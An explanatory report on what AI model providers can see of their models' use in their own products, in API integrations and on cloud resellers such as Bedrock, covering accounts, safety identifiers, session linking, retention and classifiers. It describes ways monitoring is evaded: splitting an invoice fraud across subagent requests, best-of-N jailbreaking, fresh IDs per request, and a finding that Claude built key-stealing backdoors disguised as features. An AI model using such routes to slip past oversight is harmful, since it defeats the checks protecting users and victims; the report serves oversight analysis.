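# What frontier model providers can observe in their own products and in products built on their APIs

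## The routes by which people reach a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models, and almost everyone uses them through products such as a chat app, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands, the help window on a shop's website, or a companion app with a character to talk to. Some of these products belong to the company that developed the model. Others belong to companies that pay to use the model and send it each message over an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's computers and receive answers.

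The EU AI Act has names for most of the parties, but the names overlap. In the Act's definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*), a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name. The maker of a companion app is therefore also a provider, because the app is an AI system. A "downstream provider" is a company that integrates a model into a system, even if the model is its own, so Anthropic is a downstream provider when it runs the Claude chat app. A "deployer" is someone who uses a system in their work, so the term doesn't cover a private person chatting at home.

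In this report, the provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the market, and an integrator is a company that builds its own product on a provider's model. The end user is the person who uses the finished product, whoever runs it. A chat app or agent that the provider runs is a first-party product, and an integrator's product that calls the model through an API is a third-party integration. Anthropic calls integrators "operators", and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls them "downstream providers". The Code is a set of commitments that providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Zacherl republished it as *Code of Practice* (2025).

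The Act puts extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. These are roughly the models whose capabilities match or exceed the most advanced on record, so harm from them can spread through every product built on them. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers systems, meaning finished products with an interface (the European Commission counts AI agents among them), but under the Code the model's provider commits to keep track of serious incidents.

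So a provider has to track harm in products that it may not run. What does it see through each route? If it sees much more in its own products than in other companies', how does that difference affect a risk estimate based on known incidents?

### One message, three routes

A person might type that nobody would miss them if they were gone. Anthropic's Claude is a convenient model for tracing the routes such a message can take, because Anthropic and its largest cloud partners have published a good deal about who does what.

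Suppose first that the person is using Claude's own chat app. When they set up their Anthropic account, they affirmed that they were 18 or over. Before their first message, the app gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Anthropic writes this prompt and says it includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations with care. A classifier, an automated model that labels text, also checks the message for signs that someone may need help. When it flags a conversation, a banner appears with helplines for the user's country. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, and that it doesn't reappear for about two hours after the person has seen it.

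Anthropic stores the conversation. If the reply is bad, the person can press a thumbs-down button beneath it or go to Anthropic's support centre. A worried friend can also get in touch, and Anthropic has internal procedures for handling concerns from user reports or third-party referrals.

Because one company holds all of this information, it can combine it. When a user mentions in conversation that they are under 18, a classifier flags the remark for review, and Anthropic disables the account if it confirms that it belongs to a minor. Anthropic has also tested newer models on real conversations that users shared through its feedback button. The users had expressed suicidal thoughts or other mental health struggles, and the models had to continue the conversations from the middle. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. An integrator's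 app has a feedback button only if the integrator builds one, and the feedback then goes to the integrator.

Suppose the same person sends the same message to a companion app whose maker, the integrator, buys Claude directly from Anthropic. The person signed up with the integrator and may never have heard of Anthropic. The integrator's server puts its own system prompt before the message, such as a page describing an affectionate character called Leo, and adds as much of the earlier conversation as it wants the model to have. It then sends everything to Anthropic with a key that identifies the integrator as the customer. Anthropic's own instructions are not included; Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that updates to them do not apply to the API.

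The model's training does carry over to products built on the API. Anthropic trains Claude to respond well to people in distress in any product, and it ran its main evaluations of this behaviour without its own system prompt, which is somewhat closer to an integrator's starting point. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk. In conversations of many turns the figure was 86%, which is more relevant to a companion app, where people talk for weeks. Neither figure covers Leo. An integrator's system prompt can make the model more or less careful, and an evaluation without a system prompt cannot show which.

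Products built on the API don't get the helpline banner, because it is part of the interface of Claude's own app. The integrator receives text from the API and decides whether to screen it and whether to show a helpline beside it. Anthropic also runs automated safety systems on API traffic, but there it seems to focus mostly on threats that don't resemble a lonely person talking to a model at night. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which explains why Anthropic keeps requests to its most capable models, gives jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its restrictions), state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples.

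Both companies may end up with a copy of the conversation. The integrator needs one to show the person their history. Anthropic keeps what it received for a limited time, unless the integrator has arranged zero data retention, under which no prompts or responses remain after processing. The integrator's copy is linked to a person with a name or an email address, while Anthropic's is linked to a corporate customer. An integrator can reduce this difference by registering profiles of individual end users with Anthropic, through a feature now in beta. If Leo's reply does harm, the complaint goes to the integrator's support desk or into an app-store review. Anthropic learns of it if the integrator passes it on, or if somebody works out which model the product uses and writes to Anthropic directly.

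In the third version, the person's screen looks the same, but the integrator has moved the app to Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS is a cloud reseller, a company that sells access to other companies' models along with its computing services, and it runs the model itself. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS owns one deployment account per model provider in each region, and copies the provider's software into that account once the provider has delivered a model. The provider has no access to the account, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or responses.

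AWS and the integrator control the safety filters on this route. AWS may run automated abuse detection over the traffic, and it offers content filters, called Bedrock Guardrails, whose thresholds the integrator can set. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the integrator is responsible for what its end users type. If AWS detects a possible violation, it may email the address on the integrator's AWS account to ask for an explanation, and Anthropic has no part in that exchange. AWS can suspend an integrator that breaks the terms or does not answer. AWS's *Data retention* says that where a model's terms require storage, AWS keeps the content and the provider does not receive it. However, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when that model launched in June, using it on Bedrock required sharing this data with Anthropic.

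OpenAI is in much the same position when Microsoft hosts its models. Microsoft states that prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft filters the content, authorised Microsoft employees do any human review, and reports of abuse go to a Microsoft portal.

The table sets the three versions of the message side by side.

| | Claude's own chat app | Companion app on Anthropic's direct API | Same app on Amazon Bedrock |
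|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the end user's account | Anthropic | Integrator | Integrator |
| Holds the integrator's account | No integrator | Anthropic | AWS |
| Writes the system prompt | Anthropic | Integrator | Integrator |
| Runs the safety filters | Anthropic | Anthropic, and the integrator if it chooses | AWS, and the integrator if it chooses |
| Stores the conversation | Anthropic | Integrator; Anthropic for a limited time, unless zero data retention applies | Integrator; AWS for models that require it |
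| Receives the end user's complaint | Anthropic | Integrator | Integrator |

Anthropic appears in every row of the first column, three rows of the second and none of the third. In the second column, the provider no longer holds the user's account, receives their complaints or has the means to show them a helpline on the screen. In the third, it also loses access to the text of the conversation.

### Products that mix routes

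A product's category depends on who operates the model, not on which cloud company bills for it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes an alternative to Bedrock in which AWS handles sign-in and billing, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the prompts and responses under its own terms. Microsoft's model marketplace, Foundry, includes both arrangements. OpenAI cannot observe the use of its models there, as described above, but Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry even when it runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that content flagged by Anthropic's safety systems stays in Microsoft's cloud for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. A companion app that runs on Claude in Foundry therefore belongs with the direct API, while the same app on an OpenAI model in Foundry belongs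 with Bedrock.

People can also use a first-party product through another company's cloud. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts several kinds of sign-in, and the sign-in determines how the data is handled. On a consumer plan, prompts and outputs stay with Anthropic. On a company's API workspace, the workspace's retention setting applies. When a developer signs in with Amazon or Google cloud credentials, any retained data stays with the cloud company, even though the software is Anthropic's. A firm can also buy Claude Enterprise, a plan for the ordinary Claude chat app, through Amazon's marketplace, but the product is still first-party.

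When a provider lets people use their subscription inside an independent coding tool, the provider has the subscriber's account and receives the requests, as it would in its own app. But the tool's maker writes the system prompt, decides which files and commands the agent may touch, and is the first to hear about mistakes, such as the agent deleting the wrong folder. Access can also pass through more than one company. Anthropic's user profiles come in two types, one for an individual end user and one for a company to which the integrator resells access to Claude. In the second case, both the integrator and its customer may stand between Anthropic and the person using Claude.

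A product's name is therefore a poor guide to the route. In "an incident with Claude Code", Anthropic could hold the whole exchange or none of it, depending on how the user was signed in. A news report can easily leave out the sign-in method.

### Tests and training runs

Some frontier-model activity has no customer. In a training run, the model attempts tasks and the provider adjusts it according to the results. In an internal test, the provider sets tasks to find out what the model can do, or what it will do when it has the chance. In either case, the model may have tools and a network connection, so it can harm outsiders, but there is no end user to complain. The provider chooses the tasks, writes the instructions and controls the logs.

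European law makes a similar but not identical distinction. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that wording, an internal test of a model already on the market is not exempt. The Code's commitment on serious incidents covers a model's entire life.

These runs need their own category when incidents are counted. A provider can see more of what happens in them than in any product, and they have no users or customer sessions from which to compute a rate. Counting their incidents under first-party products makes the provider's chat apps and agents look more dangerous than they are, and overstates the share of known incidents that comes from ordinary use.

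## Linking requests into sessions and to people

On the direct API, Anthropic receives every message the maker of the companion app sends, but one request at a time, and the model keeps no memory between requests. In its software library for developers, Anthropic calls conversations over its main API "stateless". The integrator sends a list of messages, and the model writes the next one. If the person replies a minute later, the integrator's server sends the conversation again with the new message at the end.

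To follow an agent's task from start to finish, a provider has to work out which requests belong together. To notice across several conversations that a person is in trouble or causing trouble, it also has to know which requests come from that person. The provider gets this information from the app and the login in its own products, but on the API the provider depends on what the integrator sends.

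### What a request contains

A request from an agent usually contains a system prompt, the history of the conversation, a list of tools and the results of earlier tool use. A tool is something that the surrounding software can do for the model, such as reading a file or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, for instance the name of the email tool with an address and a text. The integrator's software decides whether to carry out the call and puts the result into the next request. (Providers run a few tools themselves, such as web search.)

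A single request can contain a lot of information. The fortieth request in a long coding task, for example, may include the text of the previous thirty-nine. But a request doesn't have to include anything that identifies the session or who started it. If the model's last reply was a tool call, the provider can see whether the call was carried out only if a later request includes the result. The request also doesn't show what people do with the finished work.

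A provider can often recognise that one request continues another because their text overlaps. But the integrator decides how much history to send, and may replace older messages with a summary because processing the whole history every time gets expensive. An agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of the model that start with a fresh history and instructions for their own part. Summaries and subagents both remove most of the overlap.

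A provider may have to link dozens of requests to reconstruct a single session. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of sessions with coding agents including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, found that users gave more than nine instructions per session on average, and that the agent took about eight steps and eleven tool calls to carry out each one. If each step is one call to the model, an average session has roughly 70 calls. At the 99th percentile, a session had 137 instructions.

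### Five requests that look harmless

Suppose an integrator sells an office assistant, and a customer gives the assistant a task. The assistant's planning software splits the task into five parts and starts a subagent for each. The provider receives the subagents' five requests over the course of a day, among thousands of others from the same integrator.

| Request | Task for the model | What it looks like alone |
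|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a building firm's website and list the suppliers it mentions | Market research |
| 2 | Find out who pays the invoices at the firm, and their email address | Preparation for a sales call |
| 3 | Write a short letter in which a supplier announces new bank details | A routine business letter |
| 4 | Lay out the letter to match an attached sample with a logo | Design work |
| 5 | Email the attached file to an address late on Friday afternoon | Office administration |

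Together, the requests show a fraud in which somebody poses as the supplier so that the building firm will pay its next invoice into the wrong account. Real suppliers write letters like the one in the third request when they change banks, so a classifier strict enough to block this letter would block theirs too. The suspicious part is in the first two requests, which show that the sender had to look up the supplier and its customer on the internet.

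If the assistant had done all the work in one continuous conversation, the fifth request would have contained the other four, and a classifier reading it would have had a fair chance of spotting the fraud. How much a provider can see in API traffic therefore depends partly on how the integrator built its agent. Splitting work across separate requests can also hide accidents. A command to delete old backups is harmless unless, in an earlier request, the agent moved the only copy of something into the backup folder.

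### What Anthropic could measure on each route

The most direct evidence on this difference comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used data from late 2025 and early 2026 to study how independently agents work and how risky their actions are. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API traffic. In Claude Code, its own coding agent, it could follow whole sessions, and it used about 500,000 of them for some of its questions. Claude classified the data from both sources because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

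Anthropic analysed API traffic one tool call at a time because it has "no reliable way to associate independent requests" with a session of agent activity. Claude saw the system prompt and history sent with each call, so it judged the calls with some context. But Anthropic could not reconstruct how the calls combined into longer sequences of behaviour.

Whole sessions let Anthropic study how people and the agent work together over time. It measured the length of turns, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

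Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking permission at each step, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the product about ten times. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every action and stepping in when something goes wrong. Claude stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

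Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic could not calculate session figures like these for its API customers, or tell how experienced their users were.

The API sample covered a much wider range of products, from thousands of customers. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls. Claude scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the vast majority scored low on risk. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% as having a human involved in some way. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest (87%). About 8,000 calls, or 0.8% of the sample, appeared to be irreversible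 actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Some of these results are hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't know what happened outside the request. In one of the riskiest groups of calls, Claude was building backdoors to steal API keys and disguising them as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many of these cases were security evaluations. In another group, Claude traded cryptocurrency for profit, and Anthropic could not determine whether anyone executed the trades. A provider counting harms in this traffic risks including tests that had no victim, or missing real thefts by assuming they were tests.

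Estimates of human review are uncertain for a similar reason. In manual checks, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat its estimates as upper bounds. They also acknowledge that an agent that looks autonomous at the API may have a human reviewer downstream whom they cannot observe. The true share could therefore be higher than 73%.

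Sampling individual calls gives long tasks more weight than short ones, because an agent that makes hundreds of calls per task has hundreds of chances to enter the sample. To protect privacy, Anthropic's analysis tool drops any group with too few calls or customers, so a dangerous use that only a handful of customers had discovered would not appear in the results.

Anthropic has continued to publish more detailed work on its own products. A later Anthropic study of Claude Code covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, whom Anthropic can count because they have accounts. In an Anthropic pilot that gave outside researchers analyses of real use, Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 conversations in the Claude app. METR, which evaluates AI models, got results from a similar number of Claude Code conversations. The pilot left out API customers and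 users on the Team and Enterprise plans, so outsiders who use this kind of access to study harm will find harm in the consumer products first.

### Agents that the provider hosts

Requests are hard to link on the ordinary API because the integrator runs the harness, which is the software that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and feeds back the results until the task is finished. OpenAI and Anthropic now also offer to run the harness themselves.

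OpenAI's *Agents API* describes a service in which an integrator creates a session, gives it a task and receives events as the work proceeds. OpenAI runs the same harness that it uses for Codex, which summarises the history when it gets too long, starts subagents and saves the session's state so that work can resume later. An integrator can search for a session by its ID and inspect its turns, tool calls and subagents, according to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*. If the office assistant ran on this service and used its subagents, all five parts of the invoice fraud would be in one session on OpenAI's servers. The integrator couldn't opt out of storage, because the service does not support zero data retention.

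Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Managed Agents. According to the developer guide *Managed Agents*, every run is a session tied to a fixed version of the agent's settings, including its system prompt and tools. After an accident, an investigator can therefore establish which instructions the agent had at the time. Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage* describes a viewer that shows the tool calls with their inputs and results, and each thread of a multi-agent session in its own lane on a timeline.

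Hosting also lets the provider see some human review. When a person allows or denies a tool call through Managed Agents, Anthropic's service records the decision as an event in the session. It records no event when a person reads the agent's draft in an email program and discards it.

The provider also may not see the machine on which the tools run. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* explains that an integrator can supply its own computers, in which case OpenAI's harness sends the tool calls there and receives the results. OpenAI could then see a command to delete a folder and a message that the deletion succeeded, without knowing whether the folder held a company's accounts or a test copy. All of this documentation is for integrators who want to inspect their own agents. It shows that the provider's systems hold linked sessions, but not that the provider's safety staff or classifiers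 examine them as sessions.

Integrators can run much of the same machinery themselves with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit that includes parts of Claude Code. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that, with the SDK, session state stays on the developer's machine or in external storage, and monitoring data can go to whatever system the developer already uses. Anthropic could therefore hold an organised session for a hosted product but a stream of requests for one built with the SDK, even if both use the same model and very similar harnesses.

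When a user works in an independent coding tool instead of the provider's own client, the provider still receives the code, the commands and often a long history, but it loses the client's record of the session. Anthropic used that record to calculate its figures on interruptions and auto-approval. If the user presses stop in an independent tool and never returns, the provider sees only that the requests ended, which also happens when a task succeeds.

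The provider also loses its client's safeguards when people use an independent tool instead. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agent products, reports that Claude Code can only read files by default and needs explicit approval to edit them or execute commands. It can write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. The maker of an independent tool sets its own rules, and the provider may have to infer them from the requests.

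### Accounts and safety identifiers

A login links a user's sessions. If a Claude user asks for help finding a former partner's address on Monday and describes how angry he is with her on Thursday, both conversations are in the same account. The account doesn't prove who he is, and he can open another one, but the provider can ask for more evidence of his identity. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic has begun to require a government-issued ID from some users of its own products.

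OpenAI's API lets integrators attach a safety identifier to each request, a string that marks which end user the request comes from. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises integrators to make it by hashing the person's username or email address. A hash function turns a text into a string that looks random. The same address always produces the same string, but nobody can calculate the address back from it. Somebody who already has a list of addresses can still hash each one and look for a match, so the string is a pseudonym and doesn't guarantee anonymity. For people who haven't logged in, the integrator can send a session ID instead, which identifies the session but doesn't show whether the same person returns the next day.

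OpenAI recommends but does not require the safety identifier for products in which individuals interact with a model. The identifier replaces an older field called "user", according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*. It doesn't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or between sessions, so an app that offers both written chat and live voice has to send the same value separately for each.

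If the angry man used two apps by different integrators, OpenAI might not be able to tell from the identifiers that he was the same person. One integrator might hash his email address and the other his internal customer number, producing two unrelated strings. The strings would match if both integrators put the same email address through the same hash function, but OpenAI cannot count on this because its instructions allow either an email address or an internal ID and don't name a function. Even within one app, the identifier groups requests by person but doesn't show where one task ends and the next begins.

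OpenAI presents the identifier to integrators mainly as protection for their business. OpenAI added checks for dangerous biological and chemical requests when it introduced GPT-5. If an integrator's traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, it cuts off the integrator's access to the model.

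Suppose a homework app has 40,000 pupils and one of them keeps asking how to make a nerve agent. If the app doesn't send user identifiers, OpenAI sees only that the requests come from the app. It can't block that pupil alone, so it has to act against the whole organisation, and the other 39,999 pupils lose access too. With identifiers, OpenAI can hold back that pupil's answers while it runs more checks, and it can block the identifier if it is confident of a violation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar policy for its most capable cyber models, under which OpenAI may suspend one user after human review and warnings if the integrator sends identifiers, and the whole organisation if it doesn't. Under zero data retention, OpenAI also acts on individual suspicious requests, but the thresholds for users and organisations still apply.

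The block can only be as reliable as the integrator's own records. OpenAI asks integrators to make sure that blocked users cannot simply open a new account. It cannot currently unblock an identifier once it has blocked it. It also advises integrators to have their users register, and says that asking for a credit card or an ID card reduces risk further. An integrator that follows this advice may know its users quite well, but the identifier OpenAI receives is still just a string.

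### Anthropic, Google and the gateways

Anthropic's simplest equivalent is an optional field called "user_id". *Class*, a reference page for one of Anthropic's software libraries, says that the field should contain an opaque identifier and no name, email address or phone number, and that Anthropic may use it to help detect abuse.

User profiles, the beta feature mentioned earlier, can contain much more. The integrator registers a person once, receives a profile ID and sends it with that person's requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lists fields for a real name, a country, the date the person joined and their account status. A profile can also hold a hashed email address, so if two integrators hash the same address in the same way, the match could in principle show that their profiles belong to one person. Almost all of this information is optional, and Anthropic's *User Profiles* states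 that Anthropic does not verify it.

Anthropic can also deal with the person more directly. An integrator can create a link that takes its customer to Anthropic's Verification Portal, and a profile can record whether the customer is approved for a cyber programme. For such customers, a third-party integration may link requests to a person almost as well as a first-party account does. But the integrator has to set this up, and an app maker that doesn't need special access has less reason to do so.

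Many integrators reach models through a gateway, a service that gives them one interface to several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* (updated in September 2026) explains that an integrator can set one identifier, which Vercel translates into each provider's own field. Vercel lists OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic models, including some that cloud resellers run. On Amazon Bedrock, the identifier arrives in an environment that AWS controls, so Anthropic or OpenAI may not be able to read it. Google's Gemini models are not on the list, which suggests that Google's API has no matching field, though Vercel may not have connected one.

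Each extra company can also introduce mistakes. In *AI Gateway*, a post on Vercel's community forum, a developer reported that Vercel's gateway had passed on identifiers longer than OpenAI's 64-character limit. OpenAI rejected those requests, and the gateway resent them under its own credentials without alerting the developer. If this one user's report is right, OpenAI would have seen the developer's requests under Vercel's account, and an investigator who started from OpenAI's logs could have written to the wrong company.

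### Proposals for agent and session identifiers

Safety identifiers mark people, so linking the five requests in the fraud would require a separate identifier for the task. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user. The identifier would come with other information, such as the name of the company running the system, the system's safety tests or earlier incidents. If one instance started others, their IDs could link back to it. In the fraud example, the five subagents' IDs would link back to the planning software, so an investigator who found the Friday email could trace it to the search for suppliers.

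According to Chan and colleagues, an API key typically identifies a user or a device, and only within one service. A user account distinguishes between people, but not between one person's sessions. Websites that agents visit have even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that web traffic from Claude carries a label such as "Claude-User", but Anthropic doesn't publish fixed network addresses that a site could use to verify it. An attacker can copy the label, and even a genuine one doesn't identify the session that the visit came from.

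An ID must therefore be hard to forge. Chan and colleagues worry that somebody could alter an ID in transit, invent one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. They suggest encrypted connections, digital signatures and methods that bind an ID to a particular output. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes cryptographic identifiers that agents' operators could generate without a central company to issue them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could still steal IDs, or use IDs to single out particular agents and their users.

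For API products, a more basic problem is who would create the ID. Chan and colleagues mostly consider a company that runs a system and serves it to users directly. They leave for future work chains in which one company runs a model for another that serves the public. Every third-party integration is such a chain. The integrator knows when a session begins and which subagents belong to it, so the provider would need the integrator's cooperation. An honest office-assistant company might well cooperate, but a company set up to commit fraud could give each request a new ID to keep the provider from linking them.

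The strongest objection to linking requests is privacy. An ID that links requests can also gather scattered remarks into a record of somebody's illness, debts or politics, which a data breach or court order could expose. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses identifiers alongside monitoring and activity logs, and warns that these measures could also concentrate power. It calls for more study before anyone introduces them.

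The main reply is selective disclosure, giving each party only the information it needs. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see who the user is, while a website might learn only whether the system prompt contains a jailbreak. They concede that anyone who learns a user's identity can pass it on. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, mostly where an agent can move money or contact real people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

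The reply is more convincing for sessions than for people. A provider could link the five requests with a random number that the integrator created for that task and never used again. The provider wouldn't need the customer's name, and nobody could use the number to connect the task with what the customer did a week later. *TraceLab* removed the messages from its public data and replaced every user and session identifier with a pseudonym, but it is still possible to tell which steps belonged to which session. The text is harder to protect, since a long conversation may identify somebody without any ID. A random session number also would not help a provider notice the angry man, whose two conversations are worrying only because they come from the same person.

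## Stored traffic and the detectors that run over it

Linking requests helps a provider only while it still stores their contents. If OpenAI deleted each of the five requests in the invoice fraud as soon as it had answered it, a task identifier would link five records with no content. What a provider can find therefore depends on how long it keeps traffic and whether its software and staff may read it.

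Providers look for harm in their traffic in three ways. They run classifiers on requests and replies in real time, analyze stored traffic for patterns across many requests, and have human investigators read conversations.

### What each method needs

A real-time classifier works even under zero data retention, because it finishes before the provider deletes the text. Anthropic's generally released models come with classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity such as malware development, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Some outside testers and early-access partners use models with reduced cyber safeguards.

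For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) listed real-time classifiers and offline monitoring as separate protections for the company's more capable models. For less capable ones such as Claude Sonnet 4, it listed the model's own safety training and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Some users are exempt from the classifiers after manual vetting. Two requests that arrive by the same route may therefore go through different checks.

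A good classifier can still fail against someone who keeps trying. If it stops 99% of attempts to get a forbidden answer, and each attempt has the same independent chance of slipping through, someone who sends 300 variations has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting at least one past it. Anthropic calls this best-of-N jailbreaking and gives it as a reason for looking at many requests together.

The provider may not need the text to notice this attack. A count of blocked requests per account would show about 297, and OpenAI's thresholds for users and organisations still apply under zero data retention. But a count would not help detect the invoice fraud, because a classifier would probably have let all five requests through.

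Finding that kind of pattern takes later analysis, and the earlier text, or something derived from it, must still be available when the later request arrives. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes a similar example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

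Later analysis can also find harm that the customer didn't intend. An agent may keep working after the user has told it to stop, or a thief may use a customer's stolen key to make requests that each look normal. The storage period limits which requests the provider can compare. If it keeps traffic for 30 days, it can't compare two requests made five weeks apart unless it has kept the first for another reason.

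Human investigators need permission to read stored text, and the text must still be there when they have a reason to look. By default, no Anthropic employee can access stored business conversations with the company's most capable models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to the newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

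This makes the flag important for harms that are discovered late. Suppose the building firm pays the false invoice, and the real supplier sends a reminder seven weeks after the fraudster's Friday email. If no classifier flagged the requests, the provider will have deleted them almost three weeks before anyone knew about the fraud. An investigator would have to ask the integrator for its copy.

### How the rules changed in 2026

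Until June 2026, AWS did not share prompts or responses with the companies whose models it ran on Bedrock. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June briefly changed this. Anthropic classed both as "covered models", its term for models whose capabilities call for extra safeguards, and required 30 days of data retention for them on every platform. Customers with zero data retention could keep it for older models but had to turn retention on wherever they wanted to use the new ones.

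To use these models on Bedrock, customers had to choose a setting named "provider_data_share". InfoQ reported at the time that this sent prompts and outputs out of AWS's environment to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between customers and model providers. Some customers in healthcare and in Europe saw legal problems because their contracts covered AWS but not Anthropic.

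The models were available for three days. On 12 June, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users, citing a US export control directive.

Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock under a different rule, and AWS's pages appear to contradict one another because they describe different periods. The newest page covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic designated as a covered model on 9 November 2026. According to AWS, customers must now choose "aws_review" to use Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. AWS then keeps prompts and outputs inside its own environment for up to 30 days and may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. The old setting still exists but no longer sends anything to Anthropic, and customers who chose it in June are now treated the same as everyone else.

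According to a slightly older AWS page, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, automated abuse detection runs over all stored Fable traffic, and AWS staff may look at what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days. It keeps nothing for models that allow zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8, even if the customer's account permits retention.

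Anthropic's requirement led to more stored traffic on Bedrock, but AWS is the company that can examine it and that takes up any problem with the customer. Anthropic's policies for covered models, including its real-time classifiers, apply on cloud platforms too. But a classifier can block a request on AWS's machines without Anthropic learning who sent it or what it contained.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic admitted that required retention would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. Axios quoted the company as still considering retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the retention requirement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark,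 declined to run its verified tests on the model to avoid exposing its private questions.

These refusals affect what a provider can learn about risk. A hospital that stays on an older model with zero data retention is missing from the new model's stored traffic. Customers who accept storage may differ from those who refuse it in what they do with the model and in how much damage a mistake could cause.

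### Scanning text that the provider's staff cannot read

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to let OpenAI still find patterns without giving its staff the text. Requests reach the model as usual, and the prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls, where OpenAI's software examines related interactions. If the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity.

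OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer, but its staff can't open the conversation, even after a flag. The customer can investigate with its own records and share some of them with OpenAI to appeal or help with an investigation. OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer holds.

OpenAI said it would begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. By early November, it listed "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" among the data controls for its API, with a setup guide, and referred readers to an appendix of the white paper. This suggests the paper had appeared and the product was open to at least some approved customers. The listing doesn't show how much API traffic the system covered.

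According to its documentation, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention for particular customers and models, after written notice, and apply one of two other arrangements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read content that classifiers have flagged.

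OpenAI says, for at least one of its APIs, that Private Retention may keep a sample of requests as well as flagged content. A provider that keeps only what its classifier flags can find false alarms but not the harmful requests that the classifier missed. A random sample of unflagged requests would let the provider estimate the number of misses, although OpenAI does not say that its sample is random.

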